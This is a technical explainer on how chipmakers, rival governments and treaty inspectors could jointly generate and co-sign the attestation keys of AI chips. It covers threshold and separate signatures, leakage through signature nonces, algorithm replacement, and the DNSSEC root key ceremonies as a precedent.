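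Checking for duplicate keys catches only gross failures. If there were only 2⁶⁴ possible keys, a well-equipped state might be able to search them all, but the co-signer would need about five billion chips for an even chance of finding a match. If the co-signer does find a duplicate, it should stop the batch rather than reject the key and ask for another. *Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and colleagues, 2013) points out that a device which retries until its key is unique is as weak as before, because an attacker can replay the whole process.

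Statistical tests of a chip's keys may not reveal a deliberate weakness. Suppose the chip hashes its serial number together with a secret that only the designer knows, and uses the result as its key. The keys would all be different and pass every test, but the designer could compute each one. To rule this out, somebody other than the designer has to contribute to the key.

### Making the key together

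One scheme in Pigweed's specification already takes an outside contribution. The chip passes at least 256 bits of its own randomness and at least 256 bits from the factory through a one-way function to produce the secret behind its key. An inspector could supply the second set of bits, but could not tell from the public key whether the chip had used them, because a one-way function scrambles its inputs.

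Addition solves this problem, because public keys preserve it. Write gˣ for the curve point xG. In this notation, adding two points becomes multiplying them, and gˣ · gʳ = gˣ⁺ʳ. The chip and the inspector can then make a key as follows:

1. The chip picks a secret number x and sends the inspector X = gˣ, which fixes x without revealing it.
2. The inspector picks a random number r and sends it to the chip.
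3. The chip adds the two numbers to get its device key, d = x + r.
4. The chip outputs its public key Q. Anyone who has X and r can check that Q = X · gʳ.

Small numbers can illustrate the steps. Suppose g is 2 and we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If the chip picks x = 3, it sends X = 2³ = 8. The inspector replies with r = 5, so the device key is 3 + 5 = 8 and the public key is 2⁸ = 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. To check this, the inspector computes 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9, and multiplies 9 by X = 8 to get 72, which also leaves 3. If the chip had ignored r, its public key would still be 8 instead of 3, and the check would fail.

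The chip has to send X before it receives r. Otherwise, it could pick a final key that an accomplice already knew, subtract r from it, and report the X that corresponds to the difference. The check would succeed even though the inspector's number had no effect on the final key.

Even if the chipmaker can predict x, it doesn't know d, because r is equally likely to be any of about 2³⁸⁴ numbers, and so is the sum. This protection lasts only while r stays hidden from the chipmaker. On a normal production line, r would reach the chip through the chipmaker's test equipment, which could record it.

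Encrypting r would not protect it from an eavesdropper. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues explain that a device without its own randomness is deterministic, so an eavesdropper who hears everything can reproduce whatever the device computes. They therefore assume that nobody listens to the one session in which the device gets its key. For AI chips, inspectors would have to ensure this, perhaps by connecting their own sealed box directly to the chip while the factory's tester is unplugged. The chip would also have to prevent r from being read out later.

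The inspector could also compute the device key if x comes from a generator with only 2³² outputs, because it knows r and can find x by trial and error. Using several contributors reduces this risk. With d = x + r₁ + r₂, where each bloc supplies one number through its own box, the key is safe from anyone who lacks at least one of the three numbers and cannot guess it. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues suggest that a device could use several outside sources for one key, and Clipper, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s, used two seeds.

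In the full protocol, an online service called an entropy authority takes the inspector's role. The device sends a sealed commitment to x, receives the authority's number, and then proves that its public key combines the two. The authority signs the key only if the proof holds. The proof also helps settle disputes. If an authority merely handed out random numbers and a device's key later turned out to be weak, each could blame the other and a third party couldn't tell which was at fault. A chipmaker and an inspectorate could have the same dispute, so both should sign the record of X, r and Q.

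In *True2F*, Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2018) built a faster version for the small USB tokens people use to log in to websites. The user's browser takes the inspector's role and also makes a commitment. Before the token sends X, the browser sends a hash of r mixed with another random number. The browser reveals r only after receiving X, and the token checks it against the hash. Without this step, the browser could try many values of r until the public key contained a pattern it wanted. An inspector could do the same to mark certain chips secretly.

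These protocols need little computation. On a $70 home router, the protocol of Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues made elliptic-curve key generation 4.4 times slower, and True2F runs on an existing token with new firmware. An AI chip would need more preparation, because a chip like Caliptra derives its key from the fused seed at every start. The chipmaker would have to design it to store r too and add it each time.

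Joint generation prevents predictable keys, but a laptop can also follow the four steps. The inspector still needs to know whether the cable is connected to the chip or to some other device.

### What a dishonest chip can still give away

However the parties make the key, the chip ends up knowing it, and an altered chip can pass it on. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues exclude fully adversarial devices from their protection for this reason. The chip doesn't need a radio, since its ordinary signatures will do. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, a and b, that satisfy

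b·k = h + a·d (mod n)

where h is the hash of the message, k is the fresh random number for this signature, d is the private key and n is the number of points that the curve uses. Everyone can see a, b and h. If the chip picks k by a secret rule that its designer knows, the designer can solve for the key: d = (b·k − h)/a (mod n). One signature from the device key is enough, and neither X, r nor Q would give any warning.

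Simmons's hidden channel relies on the same freedom to choose k. The most direct remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature on each message. Dauterman and colleagues name BLS and a version of RSA as examples. Another option is to compute k from the message and the private key by a fixed rule, which Pigweed permits for its certificates. This protects a chip with a poor random-number generator, but it doesn't expose a chip that breaks the rule, because checking k requires the private key.

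True2F closes the channel while keeping ordinary ECDSA signatures. The token and the browser choose k together, by the same method they use for keys, so the browser learns gᵏ but not k. After the token signs, the browser uses the signature to check that the token used the agreed k, up to a plus or minus sign. Every ECDSA signature has a second, equally valid form, and the browser sends one of the two at random so that the token can't leak a bit by choosing between them. Logging in takes the token 57 milliseconds, compared with 23 for a standard login.

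A state that buys AI chips could run such a filter on the servers that hold them. The filter would reveal nothing about the private key to the state, and a foreign checker could verify the filtered signatures with the usual formula. The filter would also need to cover new public keys, because an H100 derives a new attestation key when its firmware changes, and an altered chip could hide information in its choice of key. True2F handles a similar problem by allowing only one correct key for each website. The token derives that key from a master key and sends a proof that it is correct.

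A token can still leak information by varying how long it takes to answer, which a browser can counter by always waiting a fixed time, such as five seconds. It can also do so by refusing to answer at a chosen moment. Dauterman and colleagues calculate that refusals leak roughly log₂(T + 1) bits over T uses, or about 10 bits in 1,000 uses. They recommend throwing away a token that fails even once, but a data center could hardly do that with expensive AI chips.

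The bigger difference between a login token and an AI chip is bandwidth. A login token only makes keys, signs messages and counts how often it has signed, so a browser can supervise everything it sends. An AI chip also outputs huge amounts of computed data, and an altered chip could hide 384 bits of key in that data. Filtering the signatures is worthwhile where a state already inspects or blocks the rest of the chip's traffic. Elsewhere, an altered chip could still leak the key through its much larger data output.

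### Adding a secret after the sale

The buyer can also contribute to the key later, when the chipmaker no longer has access to the chip. Caliptra has 32 bytes of one-time fuses, called field entropy, for this purpose. The chip leaves the factory with an identity key that it derives from the factory seed, and the chipmaker certifies that key. The new owner then burns random bits into the fuses. At the next restart, the chip derives a second identity key from the factory seed and the owner's bits, and signs a certificate for it with the first key. The owner records the second key and then accepts only reports whose certificate chain includes it.

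CHIPS Alliance designed this to protect against an attacker who obtained the factory seed before delivery. That attacker can compute the first key but not the second. The owner knows the added bits but not the factory seed, so, as with joint generation, neither side can compute the second key alone.

The scheme is vulnerable during registration. An attacker with the stolen seed can use the first key to sign a certificate for a false second key, so that certificate alone doesn't prove that the second key belongs to the chip. CHIPS Alliance tells owners to make sure that no remote attacker can get between them and the chip during registration, and afterwards to stop accepting other keys on the basis of the first key's signature. A foreign inspectorate under a treaty would have to follow the same rule. If it accepted any key certified by the factory identity, the chipmaker's government could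 still forge reports from the buyer's data center. Both governments would therefore need to watch the registration and keep the same list of keys.

Field entropy also lacks the check that makes joint generation convincing, because the owner cannot confirm that the second key depends on the bits they supplied. Caliptra uses one-way functions to mix in those bits, so the owner can see only that the key changed. An altered chip could therefore produce a key that its designer already knew. The number of fuses is limited, so a second-hand buyer may find none left to program. The method also does not help if an attacker reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example when a chip goes back to the manufacturer for repair.

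## Choosing who signs the certificate and under what rule

Once a chip has a device key, it sends the public half out through the test port, and somebody has to vouch for that key. For an H100, NVIDIA's provisioner authority does this alone. Other parties who want a say have to agree on how their approval will appear on the certificate and how many of them must approve.

The co-signers also have to choose which level of the certificate chain to sign. Co-signing only the provisioner authority's certificate would be easy, because new authorities are rarely created. But that certificate doesn't limit how many chips the authority can certify, so an operator could still create phantom chips. To prevent that, the co-signers have to approve the chips' own certificates.

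A factory that makes a million chips a year finishes one about every 32 seconds, so co-signers would probably approve chips in batches. The factory can hash the certificates in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash is left for everyone to sign. Each chip then carries the signatures and the hashes that connect its certificate to the signed hash. For a batch of 10,000 chips, that is 14 connecting hashes of 32 bytes each.

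### Four ways to add signers

In the simplest arrangement, each party issues a separate certificate for the same device key, under its own root. Each party can then limit its certificate to what it knows. The chipmaker might certify the model, while a treaty body certifies that its inspector counted the chip. The certificates could disagree, for example by giving one key two serial numbers, so the checker has to compare them.

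If the parties instead put several signatures on one certificate, they all approve the same text. But X.509, the usual certificate format, has room for only one signature. The others would have to go in an added field or an outer wrapper, which existing software would ignore.

With a threshold signature, each party holds a share of one signing key, and any k of the n parties can together produce a single signature. To anyone checking it, the signature looks like an ordinary one from a single signer.

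A quorum-controlled key also produces one ordinary signature, but the whole key sits in an HSM that works only when enough people present their cards. The keys at the top of the internet's naming system are protected in a similar way. The HSM enforces the quorum, so its maker, or anyone with a hidden backup of the key, could bypass it. Rival governments would therefore have to trust the HSM instead of the chipmaker. The arrangement is better suited to protecting each party's own key from its own staff.

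| Arrangement | What a checker must store | Does the certificate show who signed? | If somebody steals one signer's key, share or card | If a signer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate certificates | Each party's root certificate and the signing rule | Yes | Checkers stop counting that party's certificates | Checkers drop its root; a new party can certify the same chips |
| Several signatures on one certificate | Each party's public key and the signing rule | Yes | Checkers stop counting that party's signature | Checkers drop its key; a new party needs room to add a signature |
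| One threshold signature | One public key | No | Harmless unless the thief gets k shares; the holders make new shares | The remaining holders make new shares for the same public key |
| One quorum-controlled key | One public key | No, although the HSM may keep a log | Harmless unless the thief gets enough cards; the operators cancel the card | The operators issue new cards |

If inspectors find a phantom chip, visible signatures tell them which parties approved it. They also allow for spares. If the rule requires two signatures and a certificate has three, checkers can ignore the signature of a party whose key was stolen, and the certificate still passes. A threshold signature has no spares, and if a thief obtains k shares, every certificate under that public key becomes doubtful. The parties could limit the damage by using a new signing key for each batch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI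 Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests this for the keys that would sign operating licenses for AI chips, and also proposes that several independent parties should have to cooperate to use those keys.

Caliptra already checks the vendor's signature before it runs new chip firmware. If ownership control is on, it also checks the owner's signature, so neither party can install firmware without the other. In *Part II* of the flexHEG series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose extending this requirement so that an update takes effect only if enough pre-specified stakeholders have authorized it. Different kinds of update could need different stakeholders.

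### Splitting a key among three parties

Threshold signatures use a method of splitting secrets that Adi Shamir published in 1979. If the rule requires two parties, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives a different point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two parties can combine their points to find the secret. One party alone learns nothing about it, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. If the rule requires three parties, a curve with a squared term replaces the line, and each additional required party raises the highest power by one.

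A toy example shows the arithmetic. Public numbers are remainders after division by 23, and the base g is 2. Because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so secret numbers are remainders after division by 11.

If the secret signing key is 7 and the slope of the line is 3, party i receives the share f(i) = 7 + 3i mod 11, so the three shares are 10, 2 and 5. The public key is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. Party 1 knows that the secret plus the slope equals 10 mod 11, but its share alone doesn't reveal the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets satisfies that equation for some slope.

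To recover the secret, parties 1 and 3 multiply their shares by weights and add the results. A party's weight depends only on who takes part. With two signers, it is the other party's number divided by the difference between the other number and its own:

- Party 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2. Dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6 here, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves 1. The weight is therefore 18, which leaves 7.
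- Party 3's weight is 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2, or −6, which is the same as 5.

The weighted sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves a remainder of 7, the secret. But if the parties did this sum on a computer, whoever controlled the computer could keep the key and sign alone from then on. A threshold scheme produces the signature without assembling the key.

### Signing with the shares

Schnorr's signature scheme is the easiest to share among several signers. In the single-signer version, a signer with private key s and public key Y = gˢ picks a fresh random number u, called a nonce, and computes R = gᵘ. The signer then hashes R, Y and the message to get a number c, called the challenge. The signature is the pair (R, z), where z = u + c·s. Anyone can verify it by checking that gᶻ = R · Yᶜ.

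The formula for z only adds secrets together and multiplies them by a public number, so each party can work on its own share and the results can be added afterwards. In the toy example, parties 1 and 3 sign a certificate as follows:

1. Party 1 picks the nonce 4 and sends 2⁴ = 16. Party 3 picks 6 and sends 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18.
2. Multiplying the two gives 288, so R = 12.
3. Both parties compute the challenge by hashing. For illustration, let it be 5.
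4. Each party adds its nonce to the product of the challenge, its weight and its share. Party 1 gets 4 + 5 × 7 × 10 = 354, which leaves 2. Party 3 gets 6 + 5 × 5 × 5 = 131, which leaves 10.
5. The partial signatures add up to 12, which leaves 1. The finished signature is R = 12 and z = 1.

The checker computes 2¹ = 2 on one side and 12 × 13⁵ on the other. When divided by 23, 13⁵ leaves a remainder of 4, and 12 × 4 = 48 leaves 2. The two sides match, so the signature is valid. The checker needed only the public key, 13, and cannot tell which two parties signed.

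The parties can also replace their shares without changing the public key, by each adding its value from a line that passes through zero. If party i adds 5i, the shares 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9 modulo 11. A thief who combines party 1's old share with party 3's new one gets 7 × 10 + 5 × 9 = 115, which is 5 modulo 11 instead of the private key, 7.

But two old shares still give 7, so a party that leaves the agreement could continue signing with the help of one remaining party that secretly kept its old share. Nobody can prove that a government has deleted a 32-byte share. With visible signatures, the checkers stop counting the departed party's key.

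### From the toy to a usable protocol

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), published through the IRTF, is a full specification of threshold Schnorr signing. It fixes a weakness in the toy version, where a dishonest party can wait to see the others' nonce values before choosing its own. By running many signing sessions at once, that party may be able to combine the results into a signature on a certificate that nobody else approved.

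In FROST, each party commits to two nonces and multiplies the second by a hash of the message, the group's public key and every party's commitments. If the message or any commitment changes, so does the hash, so partial signatures from different sessions can't be combined into a valid signature.

FROST also lets a coordinator identify who sent a bad partial signature, because every share has its own public key. In the toy example, party 1's public key is 2¹⁰ mod 23, or 12. The coordinator checks party 1's partial signature by confirming that 2² and 16 × 12³⁵ both equal 4 mod 23. The coordinator handles no secrets, so it could delay a certificate but not forge one.

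A signer can still halt a session by sending invalid data or nothing. The coordinator must then restart with a different group, if the rule allows one. In a 2-of-3 scheme, party 2 could replace party 3, and the weights would change to 2 and 10.

Computing the nonce from the message by a fixed rule limits hidden messages in a chip's own signatures, but in co-signing it can expose a party's share of the key. Another party can request a second signature on the same certificate and change its own nonce, which changes the challenge. If party 1 reused the nonce 4 with a challenge of 6, its partial signature would be 6 instead of 2. The difference, 4, is party 1's share times its weight of 7, so the share must be 10. Connolly and colleagues therefore require fresh randomness for every signature.

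FROST does not specify how the parties get their shares. A single dealer could hand them out, but the dealer would know the whole key, so rival states would have to generate the shares jointly.

### Threshold ECDSA and ML-DSA in 2026

FROST would not work with a checker that expects ECDSA on the P-384 curve, because it produces Schnorr signatures and none of its five published versions uses P-384. A threshold version of ECDSA would leave the signature format alone, but it is harder to build. In an ECDSA signature, the second number is

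b = w · (h + a·d)

where w is 1/k, the inverse of the nonce, and d is the private key. If two parties hold w as w₁ + w₂ and d as d₁ + d₂, the product w·d contains w₁d₂ and w₂d₁. Each of these terms needs a secret from both parties. Threshold ECDSA protocols have extra steps to compute such products without revealing either secret, which means more messages and more code for suspicious governments to examine.

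Joint signing is difficult for a different reason with ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. An ML-DSA signer makes a trial signature, tests whether its numbers are small enough, and starts again if they are not, because a rejected attempt could reveal something about the key. A group must run this test together without showing each other the failed attempts.

NIST, the US standards agency, is collecting threshold schemes of all these kinds. It lists 60 previews from three rounds of talks in 2026, including FROST, at least seven proposals that cover ECDSA, and three for ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS). The Mithril and TALUS teams have indicated that patents may apply. Each team must follow its preview with a full package that includes open-source code and test results, and NIST was waiting until after the last talks in October to confirm the deadlines. According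 to *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandao and Peralta, 2026), public analysis of the packages will then support a report, which may recommend further processes. A NIST standard for threshold ML-DSA is therefore some way off.

The parties can use separate signatures without waiting for any of this. Each can run ordinary ML-DSA in its own HSM, with whatever internal controls it likes. A signature at the highest security level is 4,627 bytes, so four take about 18.5 kilobytes, which is trivial for a data center. Threshold signatures would save space and leave the checker's signature test unchanged, but rival states have more use for the record of who signed that separate signatures provide.

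### Who can forge and who can block

Suppose four parties could sign: a chipmaker, bloc A (where the chipmaker is based), bloc B (which buys the chips) and a treaty body. Under the 2-of-3 rule in the table below, the chipmaker does not sign. Forging a certificate means getting a false one accepted.

| Signing rule | Who must collude to forge | Who alone can halt shipments by not signing | Whose help bloc A needs to forge if it controls the chipmaker |
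|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four | Nobody, since each can forge alone | Nobody | Nobody's |
| 2 of 3 (bloc A, bloc B, treaty body) | Any two of the three | Nobody | Bloc B's or the treaty body's |
| All four | All four | Each of them | Both bloc B's and the treaty body's |
| Chipmaker plus two of the others | The chipmaker and any two others | The chipmaker | Bloc B's or the treaty body's |

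Requiring signatures from the chipmaker and two others, instead of 2 of 3, makes no difference to bloc B if bloc A can give the chipmaker secret orders, because bloc A still needs only one more signature. The chipmaker benefits more, since the other parties can no longer certify counterfeits in its name.

Under both rules, bloc B's protection depends on the honesty of the treaty body. Bloc B can be certain that no certificate passes without its consent only if the rule requires its signature, but then it can also halt every shipment. Changing the numbers in the rule can't avoid this tradeoff, because the checker applies the same rule to true and false certificates.

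Requiring every party to sign can cause frequent delays even without bad faith. If each of four parties had an independent 5% chance of being unable to sign in a given week, requiring all four would hold up certificates in about 19% of weeks, compared with 0.7% under a 2-of-3 rule. If the 5% were instead each party's chance of being corrupted, the chance that certificates could be forged would be 0.7% under the 2-of-3 rule and about 1 in 160,000 under the all-four rule. The 1 in 160,000 figure is too low for real governments, because one order from bloc A could corrupt two of the signers together.

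Visible signatures reduce the conflict because bloc B could refuse to rely on any chip it had not co-signed, while other buyers applied a looser rule to the same certificate. If bloc B withheld its signature, the chipmaker would lose one customer's trust instead of all its sales. This works only if the agreement lets chips operate without bloc B's signature. Otherwise, the parties need a procedure for breaking a deadlock.

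Advice written for companies can mislead rival blocs. Richardson describes how a company might split a key so that its staff on either of two continents could use it without the other group. If rival blocs did this, each could certify chips without the other's knowledge. They need k to be more than half of n, so that any two groups able to sign share at least one member. Richardson also advises companies not to publish k or n, because an attacker could use them to work out how many people to coerce. Treaty partners have to publish their rule, although each can keep secret which of its officials hold the cards.

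### What co-signers need to see before they sign

A valid 2-of-3 signature proves that two parties used their shares to approve a message, but not that the message is true. The arithmetic in the toy example would have been the same if the certificate had described a chip that didn't exist.

Richardson distinguishes three ways a certificate authority can fail: somebody else learns its key, it loses the key, or it signs something it shouldn't. Threshold signing helps greatly with the first two. It helps with the third only if the signers check what they sign. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing it. They note that signers in a digital currency can check that a transaction has the right form and that the people concerned intended it.

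A co-signer that receives only a list of public keys has no comparable check, so it has gained a veto and no knowledge of the chips. A signing request should therefore come with evidence from the factory:

- **Proof of possession.** Each chip signs a random number that the co-signer has just supplied. This shows that something holds the private key, though it could be a laptop.
- **A witness's record for each key.** The witness and the factory both sign a statement that the public key came from a chip in the test socket. If they made the key jointly with the chip, the record includes the numbers X, r and Q. This is the item that connects the key to hardware.
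- **Counts.** The request states how many chips entered provisioning, how many received keys and how many failed, along with the running total under the agreement.
- **The chip's configuration.** Hashes identify the approved design and the first software, and a reading from the witness's own equipment shows whether the debugging port is closed.
- **A link to the previous batch.** Each request contains a hash of the one before it. Co-signers who compare their latest hashes can then discover whether the factory has shown them different histories.

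This evidence would make it much harder to certify a phantom chip, but a factory that had copied every key could still submit a perfect set of records.

Additional signatures are worth most when the signers have separate sources of information. If bloc B and the treaty body both depend on one camera feed from the factory, anyone who tampers with the feed deceives both. It would be better for each to have its own witness or instrument, even if that meant fewer signers.

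### Replacing an algorithm that fails

A chip's certificate has to remain trustworthy for as long as the chip is in use, but the mathematics behind its signatures may not stay secure that long. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but they stated that NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA, are not affected and that there is no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

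A US National Security Agency (NSA) advisory told organizations to look for EdDSA signatures and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, among other things, and outside experts have tried to infer from it which algorithms are weak. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, and that P-384 might do as a stopgap. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out doesn't imply that it is insecure. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, but all five versions of FROST use curves other than P-384 and P-521, which is a good reason not to build a new certificate system on any of them.

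Splitting a key among several parties doesn't protect it against a mathematical break, whatever the choice of k. If bloc A can compute the private key from the public key, it doesn't need anybody's share. Separate signatures offer some protection because the parties can use different algorithms. A forger would have to break every algorithm if the rule requires all the signatures, but only the weakest if the rule accepts any one of them.

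Moving everyone to ML-DSA would be sensible, but they would all still depend on one kind of mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, found the attack far from practical. Breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA with it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The review still recommends using the highest security levels, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and making each scheme quick to replace.

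The US government is moving in the same direction. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. In its advisory, the NSA treats the ability to replace an algorithm as at least as important as the algorithm's strength, because equipment bought today may depend on the same cryptography for years.

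For AI chips, the co-signers' signatures are the easiest part to replace. A certificate is a file, so the parties can sign a new one for the same device key with a new algorithm and send it to the chip's owner. They should do this before the old algorithm fails, because afterwards a forged old certificate looks exactly like a real one. Each party can also keep its own copy of the full list of certified chips, so that the real certificates can still be identified if the old signatures can no longer be trusted.

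The device key is harder to replace. If the chip has only an ECDSA key and ECDSA is broken, anyone can compute the private key from the public key in the certificate, and new co-signatures won't help. The chip therefore needs a second key for a different algorithm from the start. Caliptra 2.0 has circuits for both ECDSA and ML-DSA, and a chip can derive both keys from one fused seed. The co-signers should certify both keys while the witnesses are still at the factory. If the chip adds the second key later and only the first key signs it, an attacker who has broken ECDSA can forge that signature for a false key.

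Public keys built into the chip to verify firmware are hard to change. Richardson warns that replacing such a key can mean recalling every device. The co-signers' keys are easier to replace because they are stored in the checker's software, which can be updated.

That convenience creates another way to bypass the co-signers. Whoever controls the checker's updates could delete the other parties' keys or tell the checker to accept a broken algorithm again. Changes to the list of signers and algorithms should therefore need at least as many approvals as a certificate does. Each government should also run a copy of the checker that its own experts have built from the published code.

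## Creating and guarding the signing keys in front of witnesses

Each co-signer has its own signing key, and anyone who copies that key can approve phantom chips in the co-signer's name. Witnesses can help protect the key because they have only a few occasions to watch, when somebody creates it, backs it up, uses it or destroys it. The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, has relied on such witnesses since 2010. An organization that monitors a treaty has built a signing authority for governments that distrust each other.

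### The key at the top of the internet's name system

An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers so that computers can detect forgeries. The signatures form a chain, as chip certificates do. The root zone, which lists domains such as .org and .jp, is at the top of the chain, and two kinds of key protect it. Verisign, the US company that maintains the list, holds the zone signing key and uses it for routine signing. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet names, holds the key signing key (KSK), which signs only the set of keys for the root zone. The part of ICANN that does this work is called IANA. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, store the public half of the KSK and check everything else against it.

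Because Verisign's key does the daily signing, IANA can keep the KSK switched off in a safe for most of the year. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers to activate an HSM that contains it. The officers come from separate organizations and cannot be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. IANA has two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, each with its own seven officers. Seven more people, the recovery key share holders, each keep a share of the key that protects the backups, and any five of them can rebuild that key. They must prove once a year that they still have their shares.

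The KSK is therefore quorum-controlled, not threshold-signed. Every working HSM holds the whole private key, and IANA splits only the key that protects the backups. Requiring three of seven officers would be a poor rule for rival governments, because two groups with no member in common could each activate an HSM.

### One ceremony from script to audit

IANA usually holds four key ceremonies a year. It publishes a draft script in advance and broadcasts the session live, and a few members of the public can attend in person, as the notice for a November 2025 session, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, explains. An ordinary ceremony goes as follows:

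1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file called the key signing request. According to CircleID (2023), it contains the public keys for the next calendar quarter, which is divided into nine slots of about ten days.
2. On the day, staff log everyone who enters the secure area. At least three of the site's officers have to be there.
3. Staff open two safes. One contains the HSMs and a laptop in sealed bags, and the officers check the seals and serial numbers. The other contains deposit boxes. Each officer brings a physical key to one box, which holds that officer's smart card.
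4. Staff connect an HSM to the laptop, with no network attached, and insert three officers' cards one at a time. Every card has the PIN 11223344, which IANA prints in its public policy, so the protection comes entirely from having the card.
5. The laptop displays a hash of the request. A Verisign representative reads aloud the hash of the file that Verisign sent, and the others compare it with the screen. If anyone had swapped a key in the file, the two hashes would differ.
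6. The HSM signs the keys for each slot, and IANA sends the signatures to Verisign. A signature can be valid for no more than 21 days and normally has to expire within 180 days.
7. Staff switch off the HSM, seal the equipment in tamper-evident bags and return it to the safes.

*Signing the root in public* (2025), an officer's account published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, adds that staff carry out every technical step while the officers observe. People in the room document, witness and countersign each action. At the end they review what went wrong, and one such review led IANA to add a plastic shield that hides the memory cards' contacts.

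Departures from the script are common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, reported that the 57th ceremony, in April 2025, was the first without any in his two years in the role. IANA records these exceptions in front of people who can object. An inspector at a chip factory should expect exceptions too, and would need a rule for telling harmless ones from suspicious ones.

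The 21-day limit reduces the harm if somebody steals Verisign's key. The thief can forge root-zone data only until the KSK's signatures on that key expire, and IANA doesn't have to sign the key again. The KSK is protected by safes and officers because no such limit applies if it is stolen.

When IANA creates a new KSK, staff must also carry encrypted copies to the other site. If they lose track of a package on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it. Agreeing on this rule beforehand avoids an argument about whether anyone opened the package.

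### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony was due, contractors came to replace the locks on the El Segundo safes because the manufacturer was discontinuing them. They had to open the old locks one last time, and one failed. IANA announced the fault and the delay the next day in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the officers, says that a certified locksmith expected to drill through the safe in a few hours but took two days. Three officers, the minimum required, were able to stay and completed the ceremony on the evening of February 15. The delay did no harm because IANA had left enough slack in its schedule.

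Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers at home. IANA moved the April ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo and held it with minimal staff. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* describes how four officers handed over their deposit-box keys and staff acted as their surrogates. The Register (2020) reported that the staff signed keys for nine months instead of three because nobody knew when the next normal ceremony could take place. The next session, in February 2021, covered another nine months.

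Signing that far ahead conflicted with the 180-day limit. IANA added an exception on April 7, 2020, 16 days before the ceremony, according to its policy's change log. The exception allows IANA to make signatures early and store them until they come within the limit. It requires Verisign's consent and the approval of executives at both organizations, but not the officers' approval.

This was a sensible choice for the DNS, since expired signatures would have stopped names from resolving for users around the world. But during that session the operator's staff had the HSM, the cards and the keys to the boxes. An officer who saw something wrong on the video could have complained, but no longer had a key to withhold.

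### One key abandoned, another replaced

IANA created KSK-2023, a successor to its 2017 key, on April 27, 2023, and installed it at the second site in July, but never used it. The reason was the end of life of the HSM, according to ICANN slides from June 2026 posted by the Finnish network operators' group NOG.fi. Nobody had stolen the key or found a flaw in it, but the manufacturer had discontinued the HSM that held it, and ICANN explains that moving to new HSMs required a new key.

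IANA also loosened its hardware requirements. It had accepted only HSMs that met level 4, the highest level of an older US security standard. It now also accepts level 3 of the newer standard, which gives it a wider choice of vendors (ICANN, 2026). A supplier's commercial decision had therefore led to a year's work and contributed to a change in the security rules. The parties to a chip agreement could reduce this risk by qualifying two makes of HSM from the start and rehearsing a move between them.

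IANA generated the replacement, KSK-2024, in a new model on April 26, 2024. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes how it then introduced the key to resolvers. It published the key in January 2025, signed by the old one. Resolvers that update automatically had to see the new key for 30 days before they trusted it. IANA then kept the key on standby for another 20 months to give the remaining resolvers time to recognize it. More than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had done so before IANA switched to the new key.

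On October 11, 2026, KSK-2024 began signing the root zone, the second time the zone's key-signing key had been replaced. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays ICANN's October 15 statement that the change had gone as planned and that it was evaluating reports of some affected systems. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief, found two individual complaints. An administrator reported that mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu Linux could no longer look up signed domains, and the owner of an ASUS router said its firmware included only the old key. IANA plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, and delete it from its HSMs in April.

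The faults appeared in equipment that had never received the new public key. Attestation checkers would have the same weakness. A checker without the new key would reject genuine chips after a root key change, and if relations were tense, one side might take the rejections as evidence of cheating. A long overlap between the old and new keys is an easy way to reduce that risk.

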